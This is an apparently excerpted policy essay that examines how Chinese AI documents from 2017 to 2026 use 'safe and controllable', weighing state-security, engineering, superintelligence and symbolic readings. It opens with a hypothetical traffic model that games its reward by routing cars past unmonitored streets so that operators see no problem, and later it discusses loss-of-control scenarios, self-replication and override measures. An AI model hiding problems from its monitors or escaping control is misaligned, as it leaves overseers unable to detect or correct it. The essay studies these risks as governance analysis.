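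But an override helps only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose the city rewards its traffic model for short queues, and the model learns to send cars down a street without sensors, where nobody counts them. The model could be robust, auditable and fully controllable, but the staff would have no reason to take over, because their screens would show that the queues had disappeared.

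## The third reading: concern about general AI and superintelligence

On the third reading, when some of the people behind the Chinese documents wrote about control and future AI, they had in mind systems that might understand that staff could switch them off, and take steps to prevent it. Such systems would be much more capable than a traffic model that learns to hide queues, which has no awareness of being watched.

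Each set of 2019 principles has only one short clause on future AI, so most of the evidence for this reading comes from what scientists and companies close to the drafting said elsewhere.

### The warnings Brian Tse collected

Less than five months before the Beijing principles came out, Brian Tse, later of Concordia AI, told a conference on beneficial AGI that China could be a partner in making the technology safe (*Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, 2019). He argued that AGI was a serious possibility within decades and that influential Chinese thinkers saw it as a potential existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. He added that political leaders considered international cooperation necessary.

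The bluntest warning came from Zhou Zhihua, a leading Chinese researcher in machine learning. In Tse's translation, Zhou expected the arrival of strong AI (AI at or above human level) to be the moment when humanity "faces the greatest survival crisis". He concluded that serious researchers who believe their efforts will succeed "should not touch strong AI". Zhou's position that people should not build strong AI at all goes further than any of the six documents, which ask for AI to be controllable or for research into its risks.

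Tse also quoted the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who feared "the irreversible end of humanity". Zhao explained his views in a long essay, which Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, summarised for English readers. Zhao's near-term worries were a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, alienation between people, and AI weapons. He treated superintelligence separately, as an existential risk, and proposed three safeguards:

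- almost limitless energy, so that people and machines need not compete for it
- a kind of bomb inside an AI system that destroys it if it tries to change its own programming
- a new world politics based on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea of a single order that includes everyone.

The bomb shows that a prominent Chinese thinker was already considering how to stop a machine that changes itself. It may not be practical, since a system clever enough to rewrite itself might also find the trigger. Zhao has not become more confident since. In a recent comment for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, he wrote that all response strategies "may prove ineffective". Noema reported that many other Chinese philosophers worried more about people losing their autonomy and sense of purpose.

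Tse quoted Huang Tiejun, who later sat on the committee behind the national principles, reacting to a 2015 open letter on AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed. Huang thought that AGI would come, "optimistically speaking", in about 15 to 30 years, which counting from 2015 runs to about 2045. Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found roughly the same date in his forecasts from 2015 to 2024.

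Tse chose quotations that supported his case for cooperation. His slides rarely include a date or a source, so Zhou's warning appears without the argument around it. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) later compiled public statements from both countries in a similar way. Such collections are good evidence that some prominent people held a view, but they don't reliably show how common it was.

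However, Tse quoted Xi Jinping and Vice-Premier Liu He only under international cooperation, while he put Zhou, Zhao and Zeng Yi under existential risk. Xi's list of new issues covered law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and Liu spoke of the "double-edged-sword effect" of new technologies. An advocate looking for Chinese leaders worried about AGI would surely have used a better quotation if he had found one.

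### Tencent and Baidu

The internet company Tencent made the most direct link between AGI and the word "controllable". In late 2018 its founder, Pony Ma, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In Chinese each of the four terms begins with *ke* (可), and the last is *kekong*. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2019) described the aim as a friendly relationship between humanity and machinery "in the thousands of years to come", a time span that suggests a concern beyond ordinary malfunctions such as a faulty sensor.

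The Tencent Research Institute divided "controllable" into four parts:

- **Effective control by humans.** AI should not endanger individuals or the overall interests of the human species.
- **Risk control.** The benefits should substantially outweigh the controllable risks.
- **The precautionary principle.** People should "ensure AGI/ASI that may appear in the future serves the interests of humanity" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).
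- **Application boundary.** Somebody should define the limits of AI's use.

Both sets of 2019 principles discussed future AI under governance, separately from the principle on control, whereas Tencent discussed it under control. Since one of the country's largest AI companies had just connected *kekong* with superintelligence, a Chinese reader in 2019 could reasonably have done the same.

However, the text is weaker than its heading suggests. In environmental policy, the precautionary principle usually means acting against a serious danger before science has proved it. Tencent asked for a good outcome without naming anything a company should refrain from doing. It was also trying to build AGI. Tse quoted a Tencent vice-president, Yao Xing, who called AGI one of three strategic directions for the company's AI laboratory, and Tencent slides hosted by the LF AI Foundation list "multi-tasks and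 AGI" as a next step.

Baidu is a weaker case, although its wording is closer to the official phrase. Tse listed Robin Li's "highest principle", safe and controllable AI, among principles relevant to safety. When Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and non-profits, the group said Baidu wanted to ensure "the safety and controllability of the technology". It cited as examples the safety-first principle in Baidu's autonomous driving work and a report on the safety of Baidu's driverless cars. These examples make Li's principle look like a concern with engineering reliability. They also suggest that the phrase was more than a claim about Chinese ownership, at least when Baidu addressed foreigners.

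In March 2019 Li called for government-led research on AI ethics. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) quoted him on "the new relationship between machines and humans", a phrase that could refer to chatbots as well as superintelligence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* describes a later, more explicit speech in which he cautioned against losing control of advanced AI, but that speech does not establish what the 2018 slogan meant.

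### What Tan Tieniu told the legislators

Tse quoted two remarks by Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision scientist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan called the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend", and wanted to ensure AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development". Tan's full lecture doesn't support reading the two remarks together as a warning about general AI.

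In the autumn of 2018, Tan briefed the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). His sentence on secure, controllable and reliable development opens a recommendation about laws and regulations. He complained that China lagged in both, and asked for legislative research and an open, transparent system of supervision. His passage on general AI comes much earlier, under technical trends, and contains no warning.

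Elsewhere Tan dismissed the fear that the third reading attributes to officials. He listed several popular misconceptions, including that AI was about to surpass human intelligence completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave people. He thought such ideas harmed the development of AI, and wanted scientists to relieve the public's "panic".

He also used "controllable" in its older sense, arguing that after the US ban on the Chinese company ZTE, China needed an "independent and controllable" system of innovation with its own chips and basic software. In one lecture, legislators heard him apply the word to foreign supply and to the regulation of AI, but not to a machine that might resist its operators.

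Still, Tan knew the Western debate. He cited the Asilomar Principles and described OpenAI as promoting "friendly AI". He also cited the American research plan of 2016 for its emphasis on general AI, but did not mention its passage on keeping self-improving systems safe. He rejected the idea of a takeover within 30 years without ruling out a later one, but the legislators probably did not conclude that they should prepare for it.

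### Zeng Yi and his colleagues

Zeng Yi is the best source for the third reading, since he led the drafting of one text and sat on the committee that issued the other. His interest in the subject predates both texts. Tse quoted him on a teaching programme meant to help students think about a future society of humans and machines and to "prevent existential and potential risks". Tse also listed the safety principle from Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles, under which designers should avoid known and potential safety problems for humans, other AI and the systems themselves.

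Zeng seems to have imagined AI as something people would one day live alongside, since an engineer concerned only with accidents would not usually worry about the machine's safety for its own sake. The same idea appears in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, where "Harmony and Cooperation" ends with a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". The phrase sounds decorative there, but Zeng later used it in the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* for a stage beyond preventing risk, and asked what people should do about AI that evolves by itself and might exploit human limitations to reach its goal.

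Zeng's comments at the launch of the national principles were about more ordinary concerns. He told Zhang that many countries were worried about deepfakes (convincing fake videos made with AI), and that many scientists were not trained to judge the "long-term socioeconomic impacts" of their work. The launch was his easiest opportunity to explain the clause on more advanced AI, but China Daily reported no explanation from him. The newspaper may have left out other remarks.

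Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, reported a survey that asked directly about strong AI and received 1,032 valid replies between May and July 2021. About 68 percent of respondents thought that strong AI posed an existential risk to humans, and about 77 percent thought that people should develop it. Both figures were slightly higher, at about 72 and 79 percent, among respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. Respondents mentioned uncontrollability most often as a risk. Zeng and Sun wrote that the worries were about whether strong AI is "safe and controllable".

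The lead drafter of the Beijing principles applied the official phrase to superintelligence, but in a report published almost four years after the principles. The survey sample was not representative, because the researchers distributed the survey partly through their own WeChat contacts. Fewer than a third of respondents worked in AI.

Huang Tiejun had also thought about the subject for years. According to Logogram, he argued in a 2015 article on a "superbrain" that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain, and that they might improve themselves recursively. He was hopeful about the result but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". At least two of the seven committee members that New America listed, Zeng and Huang, had therefore taken very capable AI seriously before they worked on the national principles.

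Huang later wrote about the danger with Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in October 2018. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which lists Huang and Gao last among its seven authors, traced the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and 自主意识的不可控性, the uncontrollability of an AI's autonomous consciousness. The last term contains *kekong* in negated form. The paper proposed judging an AGI by its capabilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly limiting its basic values.

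The journal printed the article in a series on the safety and "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) development of AI. Its editors evidently saw no problem with putting AGI risk and self-reliance under one title, so the first and third readings need not exclude each other. Logogram found parts of the article confused, such as its treatment of consciousness as both something to develop and a source of danger. The article also appeared two years after the national principles, so it can't show what Gao told the Politburo or what Huang wanted in 2019.

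### The Beijing clause beside the Asilomar Principles

The *Asilomar AI Principles* are the obvious comparison for "Long-term Planning". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, developed them around a conference in California in January 2017, and Chinese experts knew them well. The 2018 white paper borrowed their name and some of their themes. In New America's translation, it includes recommendations to make AI more consistent with human values, avoid an arms race between countries and share AI's economic benefits with the whole of society.

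Control is more prominent in a Chinese version of the principles than in the English version. The first principle is to create beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence. In a bilingual copy at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese for "undirected" is 不受(人类)控制, "not under (human) control". A Chinese drafter who read that copy would have seen the idea of uncontrolled AI in the opening line.

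The last five principles deal with longer-term issues.

| Asilomar principle | What it asks for | Closest match in the Beijing principles |
|---|---|---|
| Capability caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | None, though the drafters evidently thought superintelligence possible enough to study |
| Importance | Care and resources that match a profound change in the history of life | "Strategic designs", with no indication of scale |
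| Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the danger, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | Continuous research on "potential risks" |
| Recursive self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves | None |
| Common good | Superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and all humanity, not for one state or organisation | AI that always benefits society and nature |

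Both texts mention superintelligence and recommend preparing for it before it exists. Both also raise concerns about competition. Another Asilomar principle says developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which is probably what the Beijing AI Principles mean by avoiding a "malicious AI race".

The Beijing AI Principles call only for research on self-improving systems and set no limit on them, which is the most serious gap for a text about controllability. If the city's traffic model could rewrite itself, it might change after inspectors approved it, and the override they tested might no longer work. Both Zhao's bomb and the American plan of 2016 addressed this risk.

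Brevity may explain some of the difference, since the Beijing text covers in two sentences what the Asilomar text covers in five principles. But it doesn't explain why the Beijing text omits the words "catastrophic" and "existential", either of which would have fitted into its clause about risks. The Beijing text also uses softer verbs. Research "should be encouraged" and strategic designs "should be considered", whereas in the Asilomar text self-improving systems "must" be subject to strict measures.

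### Objections and replies

The Beijing principles don't bind the government, so their clause can't count as state policy. But a ministry backed the national principles, which contain a similar sentence. The third reading therefore has some official support if it is limited to concern about "more advanced AI" and doesn't extend to superintelligence.

The heading "Long-term Planning" is not evidence of concern about machines beyond human control. The State Council had already used "long-term" for social ethics in its 2017 plan, and Zeng's remark about long-term socioeconomic impacts is closer to that usage than to superintelligence. The clause under the heading explicitly names AGI and superintelligence, so its meaning doesn't depend on the heading.

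Official advisers also wanted general AI, which is a further difficulty for this reading. Tan considered it an inevitable trend. The white paper's list of safety problems to solve with foreign researchers ends with a call to "promote a move from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". People who regarded general AI as a grave danger would not normally call for it in such a list.

But people can both want general AI and fear it. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was trying to build general AI, signed the Asilomar Principles. The survey by Zeng and Sun found the same combination in China. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 45 percent believed both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it. Wanting to build general AI is therefore weak evidence against concern about it. Promoting it without any warning, as both Tan's lecture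 and the white paper's recommendation do, is better evidence.

### Why the national text is milder

The national committee may have chosen the vaguer term "more advanced AI" because officials, or members who agreed with them, did not accept the idea of superintelligence. Tan had dismissed fears of robot rule, and committee member Li Renhan played down talk of uncontrollable AI. A ministry responsible for promoting AI would also have had a practical reason to avoid alarming the public about it.

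The other explanation is that the committee accepted the concern but expressed it in terms everyone could accept. All eight principles are general. Zeng and the chairman, Xue Lan, both talked to China Daily about deepfakes, yet the principles don't mention them, so the committee left out specific dangers that its members took seriously. It may have left out superintelligence for the same reason. Zeng and Sun also recall that terms such as "strong AI" and AGI were much less familiar in 2021 than in 2023, which would have made them awkward in a text for all "parties related to AI development".

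The second explanation fits the wording somewhat better, because a committee that had rejected the idea could have dropped the sentence without leaving an obvious gap in a one-page text about present-day AI. The two explanations also overlap, since officials might have objected to the word "superintelligence", perhaps because it sounded like science fiction, while accepting that more advanced systems would bring new risks.

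Successive drafts would be the most useful evidence. If an early draft contained 超级智能 (superintelligence) or 通用人工智能 (AGI) and a later one didn't, the next step would be to find out who removed the term and in response to what comment. If neither term appeared in any draft, officials had nothing to remove, and Zeng may have proposed the milder wording himself. A version of the sentence from before 25 May would show that the committee had not simply toned down the published Beijing text, although Zeng could still have brought the idea from one group to the other.

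The replies to the online call for suggestions and the science ministry's own comments would show whether anybody asked for the clause or opposed it. Interviews with Xue, Zeng, Huang and the ministry staff who handled the text could fill the gaps. The interviewer should also ask for documents, because AI risk is a far more respectable subject now than it was in 2019, and people tend to remember themselves as more farsighted than they were.

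### Scientists, companies or the state

The evidence is strongest for a small group of scientists. Zhou, Zeng and Huang all discussed human-level or superhuman AI before June 2019, and Zhou and Zeng described it as a threat to human existence. They were not necessarily typical. In 人工智能风险研究 (2020), Wang Yanyu, from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still presented AI risk, including the future risks of strong AI, as a field of study that urgently needed opening up.

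Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety mainly to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists, but doubts that the statements are a show for foreigners, since many were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. Huang's 2015 article fits that judgement, because he had little to gain from discussing a superbrain that early, when it could easily have made him look foolish.

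Tencent's principle expresses this concern explicitly, and Baidu's does not. Both companies had commercial reasons to look responsible, and neither document suggests that the company would slow its own work. The case that JD.com, which had a member on the national committee, shared the concern rests on one remark about how to reach AGI. Its head of AI research, Zhou Bowen, described seven technical challenges along the way.

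The state's concern is harder to judge, partly because scientists such as Zeng worked inside state institutions. Logogram argues that Chinese intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment on their own fields until the leadership settles its view. If so, Zeng could publish a clause on superintelligence in May 2019 because the government had no firm position, and the clause would be evidence of official tolerance more than official concern.

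The same uncertainty persists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that represents China abroad, credibly claimed government support, though the association's exact relationship with the government was unclear. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about the belief that China cares about the same safety risks as Western laboratories.

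Officials had certainly come across the idea by 2019. Tan had described it to the legislature as a misconception, and the science ministry's committee included people who believed in it. The readout of Gao's lecture to the Politburo omits the text, which could show whether the top leadership heard a more serious version. An official framework discussed loss of control openly in 2025, but the only sign that the state itself had adopted the concern between 2017 and 2019 is the committee's sentence on more advanced AI, which even a member as sceptical as Li could have agreed to.

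## The fourth reading: words with little force, tested against later rules

Perhaps members as different as Zeng Yi and Li Renhan could accept the committee's sentence on more advanced AI because it required nothing of anybody. On the fourth reading, "safe and controllable" similarly had little force, and officials who wanted an AI industry added the phrase to their plans because it was customary.

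### No penalty and no enforcer

Suppose a company sold the city its traffic model without a manual override in July 2019, a month after the national principles came out. All six documents existed by then, but none gave the city grounds for a fine or named an office that would hear its complaint. The 2017 plan called for heavier punishments only for offences such as violations of privacy. The industry pledge did require a prompt human takeover, but it was only a draft.

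The growth targets were much harder to ignore than controllability because only they came with figures. A provincial official could therefore show his superiors how much the local AI industry had grown, but not how controllable it had become.

The phrase's long use also supports this reading. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's April 2025 speech on AI, Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the party's message had changed while the technology had changed a great deal. In 2018 the phrase mostly applied to systems that recognised faces or steered cars, and by 2025 it had to cover chatbots that write essays and software. If it needed no adjustment, it probably never specified much about how a machine should work.

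But a vague aim can have precise rules under it, if somebody writes them. "Safe food" is as vague and durable a phrase as "safe and controllable", and inspectors still close restaurants that break food safety rules.

### The criticism of 2019

In June 2019 TechNode complained that the Beijing principles were "still lacking concrete steps for implementation", and wanted technical detail on how to build AI that follows the values people profess. It thought the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found their text hard to take seriously because of the government's own use of AI, especially in Skynet and Sharp Eyes, two video surveillance programmes. In August 2018 researchers with funding from China's national science foundation had published models that could identify a person's ethnicity. In May 2019 Alibaba, which TechNode lists among the companies that endorsed the principles,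 brought a smart-city system with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras to Shanghai.

Cameras that sort people by ethnicity are hard to reconcile with fairness or privacy, though they fit "safe and controllable" if the phrase means that the state keeps order. The surveillance is therefore good evidence that the clauses on individual rights had little force, but it doesn't settle whether the clauses on control did.

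A lack of concrete steps was normal for AI principles in 2019. TechNode made that complaint about every set then in existence, and found more substance in the Beijing text than in the OECD's. The State Council had also given itself until 2025 to produce a first system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's safety, so a verdict in 2019 came six years before the deadline.

### What later rules can settle

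Each reading leads to a different expectation about the rules that followed.

- If the phrase was about state security and self-reliance, binding rules should protect political order or favour domestic technology.
- If it was about engineering, regulators should have written tests, thresholds and ways to override a system.
- If it was about far more capable AI, there should be rules on machines that copy or improve themselves.
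- If it had little force, officials should have gone on repeating it while the binding rules grew out of other concerns.

However, later rules are only indirect evidence of what anyone meant from 2017 to 2019. If the city fitted flood sensors in 2025, that would show that it worried about floods in 2025, but it might have started worrying only after the underpass flooded.

In the preface to a safety framework of September 2025, Chinese standard-setters wrote that the previous year's breakthroughs had been "beyond expectation". If these specialists hadn't foreseen one year of progress, the State Council's drafters in 2017 can hardly have planned for the next eight years of it.

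The institutions responsible also changed. Science administrators probably had the most influence on the risk passages of the 2017 plan, but most of the later rules came from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and from TC260, the committee behind the draft computing standards of 2016. Foreign debate also had an effect. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and credit international events, such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, with making it a respectable subject for policy. An official who worried about loss of control in 2025 may have begun to worry four or five years after the national principles were issued.

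Finally, officials have a motive to use an old phrase for new worries, since a proposal in the leader's own words is probably harder to reject. Later use is most informative about the phrase's earlier meaning where the speaker, setting and wording all stayed the same.

### Xi's second session on AI

The best such case is from 25 April 2025, when Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for laws, ethical criteria, and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked officials to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". The Chinese text has the same three adjectives as the 2017 plan.

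Much earlier in the speech, Xi told his audience to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, notes that 自主 here clearly refers to independence from troublesome foreign suppliers or interference. Xi used one term for self-reliance and another for managing risk, in separate passages that proposed separate remedies. He had also kept the two subjects apart in 2018. The 2025 speech is the best later evidence that "safe, reliable and controllable" meant more than buying Chinese technology. The evidence is weaker because American limits on chip sales had since given Xi good reason to treat self-reliance as a subject of its own.

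The 2025 speech also weakens the case for reading the phrase as being about state security. The readout's paragraph on risk leaves out national security, which Xi had mentioned alongside the three adjectives in 2018.

Specialists disagreed about how worried Xi was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's reference to "unprecedented risks and challenges" his most direct acknowledgement yet of AI safety concerns. Toner pointed out that the readout didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision, not the newer kinds of model. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Xi named no particular technology or danger. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered risks from the most advanced systems.

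Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, ranked Xi's list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. The list is more specific than the 2018 readout. But in 2017 the State Council had already asked for monitoring with early warning and for solutions for emergencies in complex scenarios. Xi was therefore partly repeating instructions that were nearly eight years old, which fits the fourth reading fairly well.

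The same issue of the newsletter covers an essay in the party journal *Qiushi* by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who wrote that AI and other new technologies must be safe, reliable and controllable. Concordia AI took this as a sign that he was concerned about loss of control of AI. The argument is circular, because its only evidence for the concern is the slogan, whose meaning is in question. Chen runs an intelligence service, and in the same paragraph he accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking others from catching up. The essay is at least as good evidence that the slogan is about state security and self-reliance.

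### The standard for generative AI

On the day of the Politburo session, the government issued rules that companies could fail to meet. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and a developer has to test its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31.

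| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Fewest questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
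| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or automatic control | 40 |

The last column is calculated from the minimum number of questions for each risk, which is 50 in the first two groups and 20 in the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

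The list begins with political content (subversion, national security and separatism), but the first group also covers violence and pornography, which many countries restrict. Discrimination requires slightly more test questions. The priorities are clearer in the keyword library that developers need for filtering, which must contain at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other three groups.

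The developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The model has to discuss these subjects and stay within the permitted limits.

The standard combines two of the readings. It uses engineering methods (samples, thresholds and a bank of test questions that developers update every month), but the harms at the top of its list concern state security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, mostly renders *anquan* as "safety", because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. That translation is defensible even for political content, since a company whose chatbot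 produces a defence of separatism didn't intend it to. Seen this way, the standard differs from the Western accident framing less in its method than in what it counts as harm.

But the standard is a poor match for the phrase "safe and controllable". The word "controllable" doesn't appear among its requirements for data, models and services, and it mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard would limit what a chatbot in the city's traffic app could write about a protest, but the model that sends cars into the flooded underpass would fall outside its main focus.

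The standard's drafting history shows traces of the other readings. The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and CSET (2025) notes that this document had gained a clause on checking the supply chain of a model's hardware and software. AI Safety in China reports that an early preparatory document mentioned models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. These dangers are the closest to the third reading, but officials left them out of the draft national standard when choosing what companies must test for, and didn't restore them in the final version.

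The standard is officially "recommended", like the computing standard of 2018, but Concordia AI describes it as a requirement in practice, because companies must submit their keyword libraries and test data when they register a service. CSET doubts that firms will follow it closely while they hurry to release new models. Even so, a company that needs approval has a reason to comply, which no company had in 2019. The standard also came out in the year of the State Council's deadline. This may be a coincidence, since its introduction doesn't mention the 2017 plan, but it counts against the idea that the whole promise was empty.

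### Three versions of a safety framework

The dangers missing from the standard appeared in another series of documents. In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, it was the first Chinese framework to explicitly describe a future loss of control. In that scenario, AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

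Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. An appendix put human control first among the requirements for trustworthy AI, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. Version 2.0 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are similar to the takeover in the 2019 industry pledge but stronger, and they have the same weakness against a machine that resists.

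Official commentary now linked the old phrase to loss of control. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) quotes Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that the new principle was meant to keep AI's evolution "safe, reliable and controllable" and to guard against runaway risks to human survival. Tencent had made the same connection in 2018 and Zeng Yi in 2023. Unlike them, Hong was explaining a state-backed document, although he was giving only his own interpretation.

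Others used the vocabulary more loosely. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, which covers two of the readings. His name also appears among the drafters of the generative AI standard. If this is the same Wang, which is likely given the laboratory's field, he worked on the rules for political content and was also concerned about human survival. In its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator looks forward to a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" ecosystem for developing AI. "Controllable" here describes an industry rather than a machine, as it does in the 2018 white paper's phrase "controllable ecology".

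TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, includes the set phrase 安全可控 in its guiding principle. The preceding paragraphs of the preface warn that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that the speed and direction of its development might exceed what people can foresee and control. None of the six earlier documents used the phrase so close to a mention of self-improving machines.

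Supporters of the fourth reading can also quote the next page of version 3.0, where TC260 gives development and safety equal weight and then, in the same sentence, makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). None of the three versions is binding. In a state television interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick regulators can hold up to a company, but not a mandatory law.

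Rules may turn out to be firmer for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the internet regulator, the economic planning body and the industry ministry issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it, and users are to keep the final decision. This closely matches the engineering reading, and it would give the city its override. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. If that standard requires companies to prove that people can stop an agent, "controllable" will describe a legal requirement for the first time.

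### Converging concerns, or political control first

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from much of this evidence. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The next month Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, introduced an interview with Sheehan by suggesting that Chinese attitudes "may be at a turning point". A year later, their views differed more.

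Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, base their case on version 2.0 of the framework, which they see as a significant evolution towards addressing the catastrophic risks that concern researchers abroad: weapons of mass destruction, misuse of models that anybody can download, and loss of human control. They also argue that the framework wasn't mainly meant to impress foreigners. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and Chinese experts from universities, state institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei worked on it. The committee drafted a plan for the technical standards to implement version 1.0 only four months after its release.

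Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that the framework isn't binding. They say control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. They describe Chinese talk about safety up to then as "predominantly symbolic". Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed the association that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They also note that China had not imposed binding safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

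Alex Colville argued the opposing case in *How China Sees AI Safety*, for the China Media Project, in response to earlier arguments by Sheehan and Singer. His article doesn't discuss version 2.0. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed a pledge on AI safety, and Singer had found a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risks. Colville replied that ten of those companies had also helped with the generative AI standard. He argued that when they promised to test their models, they probably had that standard's idea of safety in mind, with political security first.

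He also looked at sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies had helped to write. Some test whether a model identifies advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, or negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's recommended none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. On Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that there had been any "democratization process".

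Colville's evidence that political control shapes Chinese AI products is convincing, even though a handful of questions to three chatbots is a small test. His evidence is weaker on whether officials also fear catastrophes, because a standard for services that can influence public opinion will naturally concentrate on opinion. Colville claims that political control has priority, not that the fear is absent, and he thinks scientists and policymakers are right to discuss catastrophic risks with their Chinese counterparts.

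On that point Sheehan and Singer mostly agree with him. They still disagree about what the frameworks lead to. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. The best evidence against them is the passage on deception and self-replication, which could have become part of a national standard but was left out of the draft. They could answer that the passage was in the wrong place, and that TC260 published a similar scenario in the first framework only four months later. The mandatory standard for agents will be a fairer test of their prediction.

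The dispute matters little for the phrase itself, because neither side shows that "safe and controllable" decided what went into a rule. The phrase is most prominent in non-binding documents, while the standard that companies must satisfy in practice does not use the word "controllable". This is roughly what the fourth reading predicts about the words. The officials who used them still had real concerns, and have since acted on several.

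### Human control, and the name of a dialogue

By 2026 Chinese leaders had said who should control AI, which the earlier documents left open. According to The Straits Times, Xi said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". On 15 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to warnings from American AI researchers by saying that China would prevent the abuse and misuse of AI and ensure that it was "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control".

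An official spokesman had now mentioned loss of control alongside the three adjectives. Among the documents of 2017 to 2019, only the draft industry pledge had done so. But "human control" is still somewhat ambiguous. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, so an official can sincerely want both human and party control without ever saying which matters more.

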